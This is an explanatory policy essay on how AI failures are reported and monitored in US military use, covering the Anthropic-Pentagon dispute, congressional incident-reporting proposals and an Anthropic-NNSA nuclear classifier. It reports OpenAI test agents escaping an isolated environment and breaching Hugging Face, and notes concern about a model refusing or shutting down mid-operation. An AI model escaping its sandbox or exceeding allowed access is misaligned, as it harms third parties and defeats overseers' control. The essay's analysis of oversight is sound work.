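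In a strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Alignment means making a model reliably follow human values and intentions. The memo's argument is reasonable in principle, because an army that adopts useful tools too slowly may lose lives. But nobody can compare the two risks without knowing how often models fail in military use, and that knowledge depends on people reporting the failures.

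### The dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that its training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either use.

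On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He issued two designations under different laws, and courts have so far ruled differently on them. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation.

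On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

The lawsuits also made public how a commercial model works on a classified network. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not observe the model after the Pentagon deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Lin found that the government had produced no evidence to the contrary. The isolation that protects the Pentagon from sabotage also stops Anthropic from seeing when its model fails.

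Michael also counted it against Anthropic that one of its executives, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. He objected because, in his view, the contract clearly allowed that use. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the law or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Other developers may still conclude that asking what their models did in an operation could lose them business, even when the question is about reliability.

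### An invented source, step by step

Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters asks a model on a Secret network to summarise 40 intelligence reports about a foreign port. The summary cites a nonexistent 41st report, with a convincing number and date. Language models sometimes invent sources because they generate plausible text, and a false report number can look as plausible as a real one.

To notice the error, the analyst would have to look up the report. Failure to find a source on the open internet is a good sign that the model made it up. On a classified network, however, the report might be in a compartment that the need-to-know rule bars the analyst from seeing, so an invented source is hard to distinguish from a secret one. A hurried analyst might pass the summary on to readers who have even less chance of checking it.

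If the analyst does suspect a fault, the evidence is the prompt (the instructions and reports given to the model), the output and the system's logs, all of which are on the Secret network. The Pentagon and the contractors who run the system can presumably read this evidence if their staff have the right clearances and a need to know. Whether the developer can read it depends on the contract. The table compares the court's account of Claude Gov with the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

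| Question | Claude Gov | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer read prompts? | No | Not specified |
| What automatic monitoring is there? | A monitor gives prompts risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, programs that look for prohibited uses |
| Can the monitoring intervene? | No | Not specified in detail |
| What do the developer's staff do? | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
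| How does a correction arrive? | Anthropic trains a new model, which others then test | OpenAI can update its classifiers; the process for a new model is not specified |

Neither kind of monitoring would be likely to catch the invented report. The Claude Gov monitor scores prompts, and the error is in the output. OpenAI says its classifiers are meant to check that nobody uses its models for prohibited purposes such as domestic surveillance, and a false citation in a routine summary isn't a prohibited use. Someone would probably have to report the error for the developer's safety staff to learn of it.

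In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Anthropic needed someone to describe the failure, and the agency's staff could do so without disclosing classified military information.

OpenAI's provision for keeping cleared staff "in the loop" could let a safety researcher see the real prompt and output on a secret network. The researcher might then recognise a fault that had already appeared elsewhere. But "in the loop" could mean anything from reading the logs every day to answering an occasional question. A clearance also does not give a company the right to see the evidence. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic still cannot see what its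 military users ask Claude. OpenAI's arrangement also would not help analysts at the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency. The Pentagon confirmed in March 2026 that those agencies would need a separate agreement.

Google may be less involved. Its reported contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no veto over lawful operations. According to Fudan University's analysis, a Google spokesperson described the arrangement as access to commercial models under standard industry terms.

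#### Reproducing the fault

Most of the developer's engineers have no clearance, so they need an unclassified version of the problem. A cleared person could write 40 harmless reports about an imaginary port, keeping whatever might have confused the model, such as the length of the documents, the format of their numbers, a gap in the sequence or two reports that contradict each other. Sandia's engineers used a similar method in the late 1960s, studying weapon circuits by drawing the wiring of an imaginary electric stove. An official would then have to confirm that the invented reports revealed nothing secret. OpenAI's published terms include no procedure for this.

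The engineers would also need the same version of the model, its settings and any hidden instructions that a contractor had added. Otherwise they could not tell whether the fault came from the model or from the software that fetched the reports. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a model's output is usually partly random. For a fault that appears independently in 1% of runs, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it never appears, the fault may be rarer than they assumed, or the imaginary reports may lack the detail that triggered it. Only somebody with access to the original reports can investigate the second possibility.

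#### Returning a fix to the closed network

A deployed Claude model does not change on its own. This helps engineers study a fault, because the fault stays the same while they work, but it remains on the network until somebody replaces the model. Anthropic cannot send a small correction, as it could for ordinary software, so it has to train a new model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then check the new model for security and test it on prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

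Getting a new model onto classified networks can be slow. In February 2026, people familiar with the dispute estimated that if the military dropped Claude, it might need three months or longer to regain access to a comparably powerful tool on those networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). That estimate is for changing suppliers, and a new version from the same company might arrive faster. In June, President Trump issued a national security memorandum that gave officials 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

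Managers could warn the analyst's colleagues the same day to look up every cited report, without waiting for a new model. A programmer on the network could also write a check that compares each report number in a summary with the list of reports the model received. A clear message to Patriot crews could also have reduced the risk at Dhahran until the software fix arrived. But somebody has to understand the fault well enough to write a specific warning, and has to know which other units use the model.

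#### Who else would learn

If a model shows a problem on a classified network, civilian users of a related model might never hear about it. People on classified networks can learn more easily from problems in commercial models, since they can read public reports about them. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require large AI contractors to report worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon. But the Pentagon would be the first to know about a problem on a classified network, and the contractor would need a report from it.

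People outside the government might not even learn whether a model contributed to a failure. In February 2026 an explosion at a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 165 people. An American official told the Associated Press that the United States had "very likely" carried out the strike. Public evidence does not show whether an AI system helped choose the target, and Fudan University's analysis does not claim that one did. Investigators with the targeting records might be able to rule AI out, but other people cannot check.

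Secrecy is only part of the difficulty. Some businesses also keep their prompts from AI developers, to protect trade secrets or customers' privacy, but they can still choose to send the developer an example of a failure. An analyst on a classified network would need permission to do the same, and might have to spend days preparing a safe version of an error that took seconds to correct by hand. Many people would fix the summary without reporting the error, even if nobody discouraged reports.

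There are good reasons to keep the original evidence secret. The prompt would reveal which port interested the United States, and the 40 reports might help an enemy identify an informant. If a developer's staff could read every prompt from every military customer, foreign spies would have a strong reason to recruit one of them. Security testing also protects the network from a faulty or malicious replacement model. A sanitised report avoids most of these dangers, but someone needs the time and authority to produce it.

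### A civilian spacecraft on a secret mission

The space shuttle is an earlier example of a civilian machine used in secret. In December 1988, NASA flew the shuttle Atlantis on STS-27, a classified mission for the Pentagon. About 85 seconds after launch, insulation from the nose of a booster rocket broke off and struck the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. Engineers saw the impact on film of the launch, and the crew inspected the tiles with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm.

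Robert Gibson, the mission's commander, later recalled thinking the damage looked bad enough to kill the crew. Because the mission was secret, the crew had to send the pictures over a slow encrypted link, which blurred them. Engineers on the ground decided that the damage was no worse than on earlier flights. After Atlantis landed safely, inspectors found more than 700 damaged spots and one missing tile. A metal plate behind the missing tile may have kept the heat from burning through.

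In this case, secrecy impaired communication between the crew, who could see the damage, and the engineers who understood the spacecraft, even though those engineers had permission to work on the mission. A developer's cleared staff could face the same problem if they received only a brief description of a model's failure. However, better pictures might have made little difference, because the crew could not repair the tiles in orbit. Gibson's recollections are the main evidence for what the crew and the engineers said to each other.

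STS-27 does not explain the loss of the shuttle Columbia in February 2003. Foam from Columbia's external fuel tank broke a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, so both the source of the debris and the damaged part were different from those on STS-27. NASA's engineers had also been able to examine Atlantis after it landed from STS-27 and to investigate the cause of the damage. By 2003 NASA had plenty of evidence about debris, but the board that investigated Columbia found that the agency had come to accept debris strikes over many flights, most of them unclassified.

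### What section 1533 requires

Congress has told the Pentagon to assess its AI systems more consistently. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets defence policy, creates a team led by the chief digital and AI officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing models, covering performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. It must also set guidelines for buying future models, decide how closely to examine a model based on the risk of its use, and create a process for approving uses.

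| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The Pentagon sets up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Officials responsible for specialised areas are in place |
| 1 June 2027 | The team finishes the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The Pentagon finishes assessing its major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The team disbands |

The assessments could therefore arrive 20 months after the May 2026 agreements. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon may have replaced some models by the time it has to assess them. They acknowledge that the task is difficult and that Congress sometimes sets deadlines too short to meet. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of major milestones, which gives legislators a chance to ask about progress.

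The law defines a major system as one that at least 500 people in the department use each year. It excludes systems that are only in research, development, testing or evaluation and that the military has not deployed for operations. These limits keep the work manageable, but Basumallik and colleagues worry that the most powerful systems may have few users. Secret programmes are especially likely to be small because the need-to-know rule limits how many people can join. The 500-user threshold would cover a tool that helps 5,000 people write emails but not one that helps 40 people choose targets, even though the targeting tool could do much more harm.

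Compartmentalization could also lower the count. Suppose ten secret programmes each give the same model to 400 people. Together they have 4,000 users, well above the threshold, but if officials treat each programme's version as a separate system, none of the ten qualifies. The team could avoid this by counting every user of the underlying model, but only if it has permission to know about all ten programmes.

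Section 1533 focuses on assessing and approving models, and the duties that Basumallik and colleagues list do not include recording failures in use. Section 1061 of the same act shows how Congress could ask for information without exposing secrets. It requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving its rules on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, but classified details can go in an annex.

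### Fewer independent testers

While Congress was adding duties, the Pentagon was shrinking the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, one of the offices best placed to check the results. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of weapons and other equipment. Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, not to the officials who buy the equipment, so its staff, who have security clearances, can provide outside review.

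In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services have their own testing organisations, so some overlap was plausible. But those organisations belong to the services that want the equipment. The Drell panel had criticised the same kind of conflict of interest in reviews of nuclear weapon safety.

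The cuts to the testing office were motivated by money and speed, not secrecy, but secrecy makes them matter more. Thousands of outsiders can test a publicly released model and publish what they find, while the official testers may be the only independent people who can examine a model on a classified network. No public evidence shows that the smaller office has missed a particular AI failure, but such evidence would probably be classified.

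### Khlaaf and West on safety thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that the deeper problem is the standard itself. They discuss risk thresholds, the levels of danger a society will accept from a technology. Cold War engineers set these thresholds for nuclear systems, and engineers still assess other defence equipment against similar ones. Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI.

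Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced established safety engineering with looser, poorly defined standards of their own, and have used fear of an arms race to justify adopting military AI faster. They say that accepting less reliable systems to stay ahead of a rival can itself weaken national security. They want AI models in defence to meet the same kind of threshold as other safety-critical equipment.

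Hegseth's memo, which came out the following year, fits Khlaaf and West's description of haste lowering the standard. But the same error threshold would not suit every military use of AI. It makes sense to accept more errors in a summary, which an analyst can check before acting on it, than in a missile strike, which nobody can take back. Their argument is strongest where a model's output reaches a weapon quickly and people have little time to examine it. It also applies when a tool approved for summaries gradually starts helping to choose targets, because the original tests may no longer be adequate for the danger.

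Testers would also struggle to show that a model meets a strict threshold. Walske's standard for nuclear weapons allowed one premature detonation in a million accidents, and engineers tried to meet it by combining simple parts whose failures they could study separately. Nobody can yet divide a language model into such parts, so testers mostly have to test the model as a whole. If a model makes no serious error in 3,000 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, ten million prompts would produce about 10,000 serious errors, and users would encounter many of them even if the test office were fully staffed.

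## Reporting AI failures in the Pentagon and in industry

Tests will miss some rare errors, so the Pentagon also needs to hear from the people who build and use its AI models. In 2026 members of Congress proposed two ways to collect reports from them. The House version of the 2027 defence authorisation act would create a central reporting programme inside the Pentagon. A Senate bill by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to report problems with their models and security to the Pentagon. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

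### What would count as an incident

A House subcommittee proposed the central programme in May 2026, as section 1501 of its part of the defence act. The text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, covers the Pentagon's AI systems from development and testing through to purchase and use. An event counts as an incident if an AI system does any of the following:

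- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades performance or reliability, in real use or in realistic conditions;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last condition covers near misses. The Navy's categories for nuclear weapon accidents, by contrast, depended mainly on the harm done.

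Section 1501 also covers vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses or systemic issues that could affect a mission, compromise a system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. An engineer could therefore report a flaw found while studying a model, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

The definitions still leave room for judgement. In the earlier example, an analyst's AI summary cites an invented intelligence report. That error would probably count as a near miss if the summary might have influenced the choice of a target, but the possible harm might not be "significant" if it concerned routine traffic at a port. The analyst could report a vulnerability instead, but cannot tell from one false citation whether the fault is systemic. The Pentagon would learn whether it is only if it told people to report such errors anyway.

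### How the Pentagon would handle a report

Under section 1501, the Secretary of Defense would have to require "prompt" reporting to a designated official. The section does not specify who must report or set a deadline, whereas the Navy's SUBSAFE programme allows 24 hours to report a significant breach. The official would put the reports into a standard form, look for trends and sort each problem by the response it needs.

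| Response needed | What section 1501 requires next |
|---|---|
| Local | Nothing further |
| Programme level | The official coordinates any response the Secretary considers appropriate, such as repairs, retesting or limits on use |
| Department-wide | The same, plus a written plan for correcting the problem and a check that any fixes in the plan are in place before use continues |

The official would sort problems only after receiving the reports. Between 1957 and 1967, by contrast, the Pentagon judged hundreds of nuclear weapon incidents too minor to report to Sandia. If five headquarters each reported a single false citation that looked trivial on its own, the official could see the pattern and ask for a department-wide response.

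Only the department-wide category could halt the use of a faulty model, so managers would have a reason to argue that their problem belongs in a lower category, especially during a war. The rule leaves some flexibility, because the plan could rely on a simple precaution. For false citations, the Pentagon might keep the model in use, tell users to look up every source, and check that units had received the instruction.

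Section 1501 also calls for a way to quickly share logs, system data and information about the model when an analysis requires them. This could help investigators examine failures in a model such as Claude Gov, whose developer cannot see users' prompts. But the section does not guarantee that the official would have access to every secret compartment, and it does not specify whether the developer's engineers could see the logs.

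Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report problems through a protected process. If someone reported a problem in good faith, the Pentagon could not retaliate against them "on the basis of that report alone". Separate procedures would protect classified and commercially sensitive information. These would be essential because any pooled record of weaknesses would attract spies.

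Each year from 2027 to 2031, the Secretary would send the congressional defence committees the number of reports in each category, a summary of trends and corrections, and any recommended policy changes. This annual report would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Section 1501 does not require anyone to publish the annual report. The programme has no end date, so it could continue after the last annual report in 2031.

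### The programme's progress through Congress

The full House Armed Services Committee kept the programme but renumbered it as section 1502 when it sent the defence act to the House on 15 June 2026. The committee's text, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), added several kinds of incident, including a system's failure to respond to an operator's order to disengage and behaviour that raises concerns about "system control and autonomy".

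The committee also expanded the annual report. For each AI incident that killed or injured an American service member, the Pentagon would have to describe what happened, the cause and any corrections. It would not have to do so for deaths of civilians or allied troops. If this rule had applied to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the Pentagon would have had to describe the death of the American pilot but not those of the two British airmen.

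The House passed the defence act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. Members could still amend the act on the House floor, so the committee's text is firm evidence only that the programme survived until June.

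The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own version, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026). It is unclear whether that version includes a similar programme. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's act with the Senate committee's version.

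On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the defence act was ready to pass if the Senate could attach it to another bill. According to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, he thought negotiators might release the text of a combined deal that weekend. The fate of the reporting programme was therefore still undecided. If Congress drops it, the Secretary of Defense could probably create a similar one by order, but a later Secretary could cancel it just as easily.

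### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

The Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, is mainly meant to protect the Pentagon from weak security at AI companies. Banks told Vincent that it would give the Pentagon the visibility "to stop insider threats", while Gillibrand emphasised the danger of deploying powerful AI without safeguards. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

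The rules would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. These companies would have to describe their security measures and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous action nobody had asked for.

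The $100 million threshold would probably cover the largest developers, since the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025. But the size of a contract is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. A small company that sold the Army a targeting tool for $20 million might not have to report, while a large company that supplied a writing assistant would.

Companies would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, counted from when they discover that the problem is "material". Starting the count then is partly reasonable, because engineers see odd behaviour all the time and need to work out which cases matter. But a company could study a problem for months before the seven days began. An additional deadline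 for a preliminary notice would reduce this risk.

Companies would also have to certify at least once every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate and complete. This would make somebody at the company check it regularly, but a developer could release a new model the day after certifying.

| | House committee's programme | Banks and Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Not fully specified; military staff and contractors have a protected process | Companies with large Pentagon AI contracts |
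| Main subject | Failures, near misses and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI | Companies' security, and vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour in their models |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours or seven days |
| Regular update | Annual report to Congress | Certification at least every 90 days |

The two proposals would work better together because the Pentagon's users see how a model fails in military work, while the developer sees how it fails in its laboratory and among its other customers. An official who received both kinds of report could notice that an error on a Secret network matched one the company had already found.

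### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested how well the rules for civilian AI produce this kind of information. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, disclosed a significant breach of its systems and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, and the agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

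Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the law had required OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which their laws define identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody had reported any physical injury. The fourth applies only if all of these conditions are true:

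- The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This did not happen in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The event demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first condition depends on whether the agents deceived anyone or simply used every available means to finish their task. The second was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability and had not planned an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the third the hardest to satisfy, and concluded that the state laws arguably did not apply.

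European law was no clearer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But it defines these mainly by the harm they cause, and it exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on sale. The European Commission also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure.

OpenAI's public explanation therefore seems to have been largely voluntary. Arnold and Llerena list many details that were still missing in late July, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A mandatory report might not have included these details either, because the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

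Even so, outsiders learned much more than they probably would have about a similar event on a classified network. The victim could speak publicly, and its statement put pressure on whoever was responsible to explain. Researchers, including some at OpenAI and its competitors, then publicly discussed the evidence and identified gaps in it.

Section 1501 would clearly cover a similar breach during one of the Pentagon's own tests. It might not cover a test in a company's laboratory, because it applies to AI systems "within the Department of Defense". The Banks and Gillibrand bill would fill part of this gap. OpenAI would probably be large enough to fall under its rules, and the agents had acted without express instructions, so the Pentagon would have received a report. The bill would not have given the public any more information.

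### How broad should a reporting rule be?

The state laws' fourth category requires several uncertain conditions at once, whereas section 1501 needs only one of its conditions to be true. The difference is large. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's lawyers think an event has a 70% chance of meeting each of two conditions and a 30% chance of meeting a third, and that the three are independent. The chance that it meets all three is

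0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.15,

while the chance that it meets at least one is

1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.94.

If a company reports only when it thinks the law probably requires a report, it would report under the second rule but not the first. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need a report before they can tell whether an event involved deception or increased the risk to the public. A law that makes companies settle these questions before they report defeats much of its purpose.

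A broad rule creates more work. If one in a thousand of the 1.3 million people who have used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform filed a report each week, the official would receive about 1,300 a week, or 68,000 a year. That volume is manageable with enough staff. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers, has handled roughly 100,000 in a year. But section 1501 does not specify any staff for the programme, and nobody will learn from the reports if they are not read.

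Arnold and Llerena suggest that a broad reporting rule require only a short notice for most events and a detailed report for the few that need one. They also suggest periodic reports for less urgent problems, so that engineers can concentrate on fixing a fault before they write about it. To file a short notice, an analyst who found a false citation might only need to press a button that saves the prompt and the answer on the secret network.

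### Contractors' objections

Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises government contractors, called the definitions in section 1501 "incredibly broad" in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) and noted that the draft does not define harm. It also warned that companies might hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if every vulnerability could lead to a report.

The concern about unfinished models is partly justified. Testers often try to make a model break its rules, and each success could technically count as operating outside approved limits. A team could produce hundreds of such "incidents" in a day without learning anything unexpected. But exempting all tests would be a mistake, because the Hugging Face breach began in one. The state laws have a better exception, which covers evaluations designed to bring out the behaviour in question. A similar exception would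 let the Pentagon hear about surprises in testing without also receiving reports of expected failures.

Wiley Rein also thought the protection for those who report failures might be weaker than contractors hoped. The Pentagon could not penalise a company for the report alone, but it might find the same facts in the system's logs and act on those. Safety privilege goes further by keeping witnesses' statements out of disciplinary cases. The rule against retaliation applies only to the Pentagon, so a contractor's employees might still fear retaliation from their own managers. Other federal law protects contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing and public danger, but it might not cover reports of near misses.

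Complete immunity would be hard to defend because a company could knowingly sell an unsafe product and escape the consequences by reporting it first. American aviation uses a compromise in which regulators generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA also removes names and other identifying details from the reports, and it has no power to punish anyone.

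Under section 1501, the same official would receive candid reports and coordinate limits on the use of faulty systems. That authority could help get problems fixed, as it does in SUBSAFE, but it might discourage programme managers from reporting them. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by having a separate office collect reports and remove names before passing them on. Contractors would still need to trust the arrangement, which may be harder now that a Pentagon official has held an Anthropic executive's question against the company.

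Congress could also discourage reporting if it treated every rise in the annual total as a failure, because managers would then have a reason to keep the number low. A rise from 500 reports to 5,000 might mean that the models had become less reliable, that more people were using them or that staff had become more willing to report problems. Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard, but they cannot show how common it is unless officials also know how many people used the system and what share of problems they reported.

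### Europe's military exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a government or a company. The main reasons given in the act's preamble are that national security remains the responsibility of individual EU countries and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. EU governments can still require their armed forces to report AI failures, but the act does not oblige them to.

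The exclusion depends on use, so if a company sells one version of a model to an army and another to European businesses, the act still covers the civilian version. But if the military version fails on a classified network, the developer may never find out and so have nothing to report. Even if the developer did find out, secrecy rules might prevent it from telling a European regulator.

Information could move more easily from Europe to the Pentagon. Arnold and Llerena note that the act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. The Pentagon might therefore learn about a dangerous fault from a civilian incident in Europe, but European regulators might not hear about the same fault if the Pentagon found it first.

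### Would lessons reach civilian developers?

Collecting reports in one place can help prevent repeat accidents only if someone passes on the lessons. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's reporting system began in 1976, partly in response. Its staff alert people who can correct a hazard, and they publish reports without names so that any airline can learn from them.

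Section 1501 would allow a similar exchange but would not require one. The official would issue alerts and share lessons "as appropriate", and could presumably send them to the developer of a faulty model. But the official would not have to tell the developer, prepare a sanitised report for engineers without clearances or explain a decision to withhold one. Under time pressure, the official might warn only military users.

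The Banks and Gillibrand bill would mostly bring information into the Pentagon. It also provides for voluntary guidance to contractors, which might pass on some security lessons. A developer is less likely to learn from that guidance why its model invented a source on a classified network.

Two other proposals could supply part of the missing channel. Section 1507 of the House committee's defence act would lead to rules requiring many federal contractors to have a way of receiving reports about security vulnerabilities in their systems. Pentagon officials would then have somewhere to send warnings, but they would not have to send them, and an AI failure such as an invented source may not count as a security vulnerability. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, support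 the voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws. The Pentagon could contribute sanitised reports to that programme.

A modest change to section 1501 would help more. Congress could require the official to decide, within a fixed time, whether a fault might affect other versions of a model and whether the Pentagon could safely describe the fault to the developer. The annual report could then state how often the Pentagon told developers about faults and how long it took.

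Section 1086 of the House committee's text includes a similar measurement. It would require the Pentagon to report how long its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group takes to turn an operational problem into a change in doctrine, training or purchasing, and the average time to develop and deploy software fixes. According to Bill Sponsor's copy, the reports would also list purchasing programmes whose contracts had delayed the adoption of lessons. Congress would learn much more from comparable figures for AI incidents than from the number of reports alone.

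## Classified nuclear knowledge in the testing of civilian AI

The reporting proposals in Congress depend on somebody noticing that an AI model has failed. A company's own staff may be unable to notice when a model releases nuclear weapon secrets. If a commercial model answers a question about weapons with a detailed technical claim, the claim could be wrong, already public, or both secret and correct, and engineers without access to the secrets cannot tell which. A government weapons scientist could tell, but might reveal the secret just by confirming the claim.

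When OpenAI tested its o1 model for nuclear risks in 2024, it used no classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some steps in developing a weapon. It believed, based on the unclassified evidence, that the model with its safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon. It added that a comprehensive test would need the US Department of Energy's involvement.

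### How Anthropic and the government built a classifier

The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts red teamed the model, meaning they deliberately tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Because the model was tested in that environment, testers could use classified knowledge in their questions without giving it to the company.

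After a year of red teaming, the two organisations started work on a safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. They developed it in five steps:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic's team.
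2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, from examples that the NNSA supplied.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to show the government its customers' conversations, and the NNSA did not have to show Anthropic its classified tests. The list of indicators worked like a sanitised report of the red teaming.

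Each corrected label can reveal to the company a little about what the government considers dangerous, much as American hints once helped French warhead designers. The NNSA could limit this risk by choosing which examples to supply.

### What the test figures mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

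These figures also give a rough idea of what was in the test. All the errors were missed prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the miss rate multiplied by the share of prompts that were worrying. That share was about

0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If the final test used about 300, roughly 220 were worrying and 80 were harmless. The absence of false alarms among the harmless prompts is encouraging, but with a sample of 80, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/80, or nearly 4%, at the 95% confidence level.

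Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in real use, because almost all conversations are harmless. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is worrying and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Among a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 worrying ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine, so Anthropic would need a second check before acting on them.

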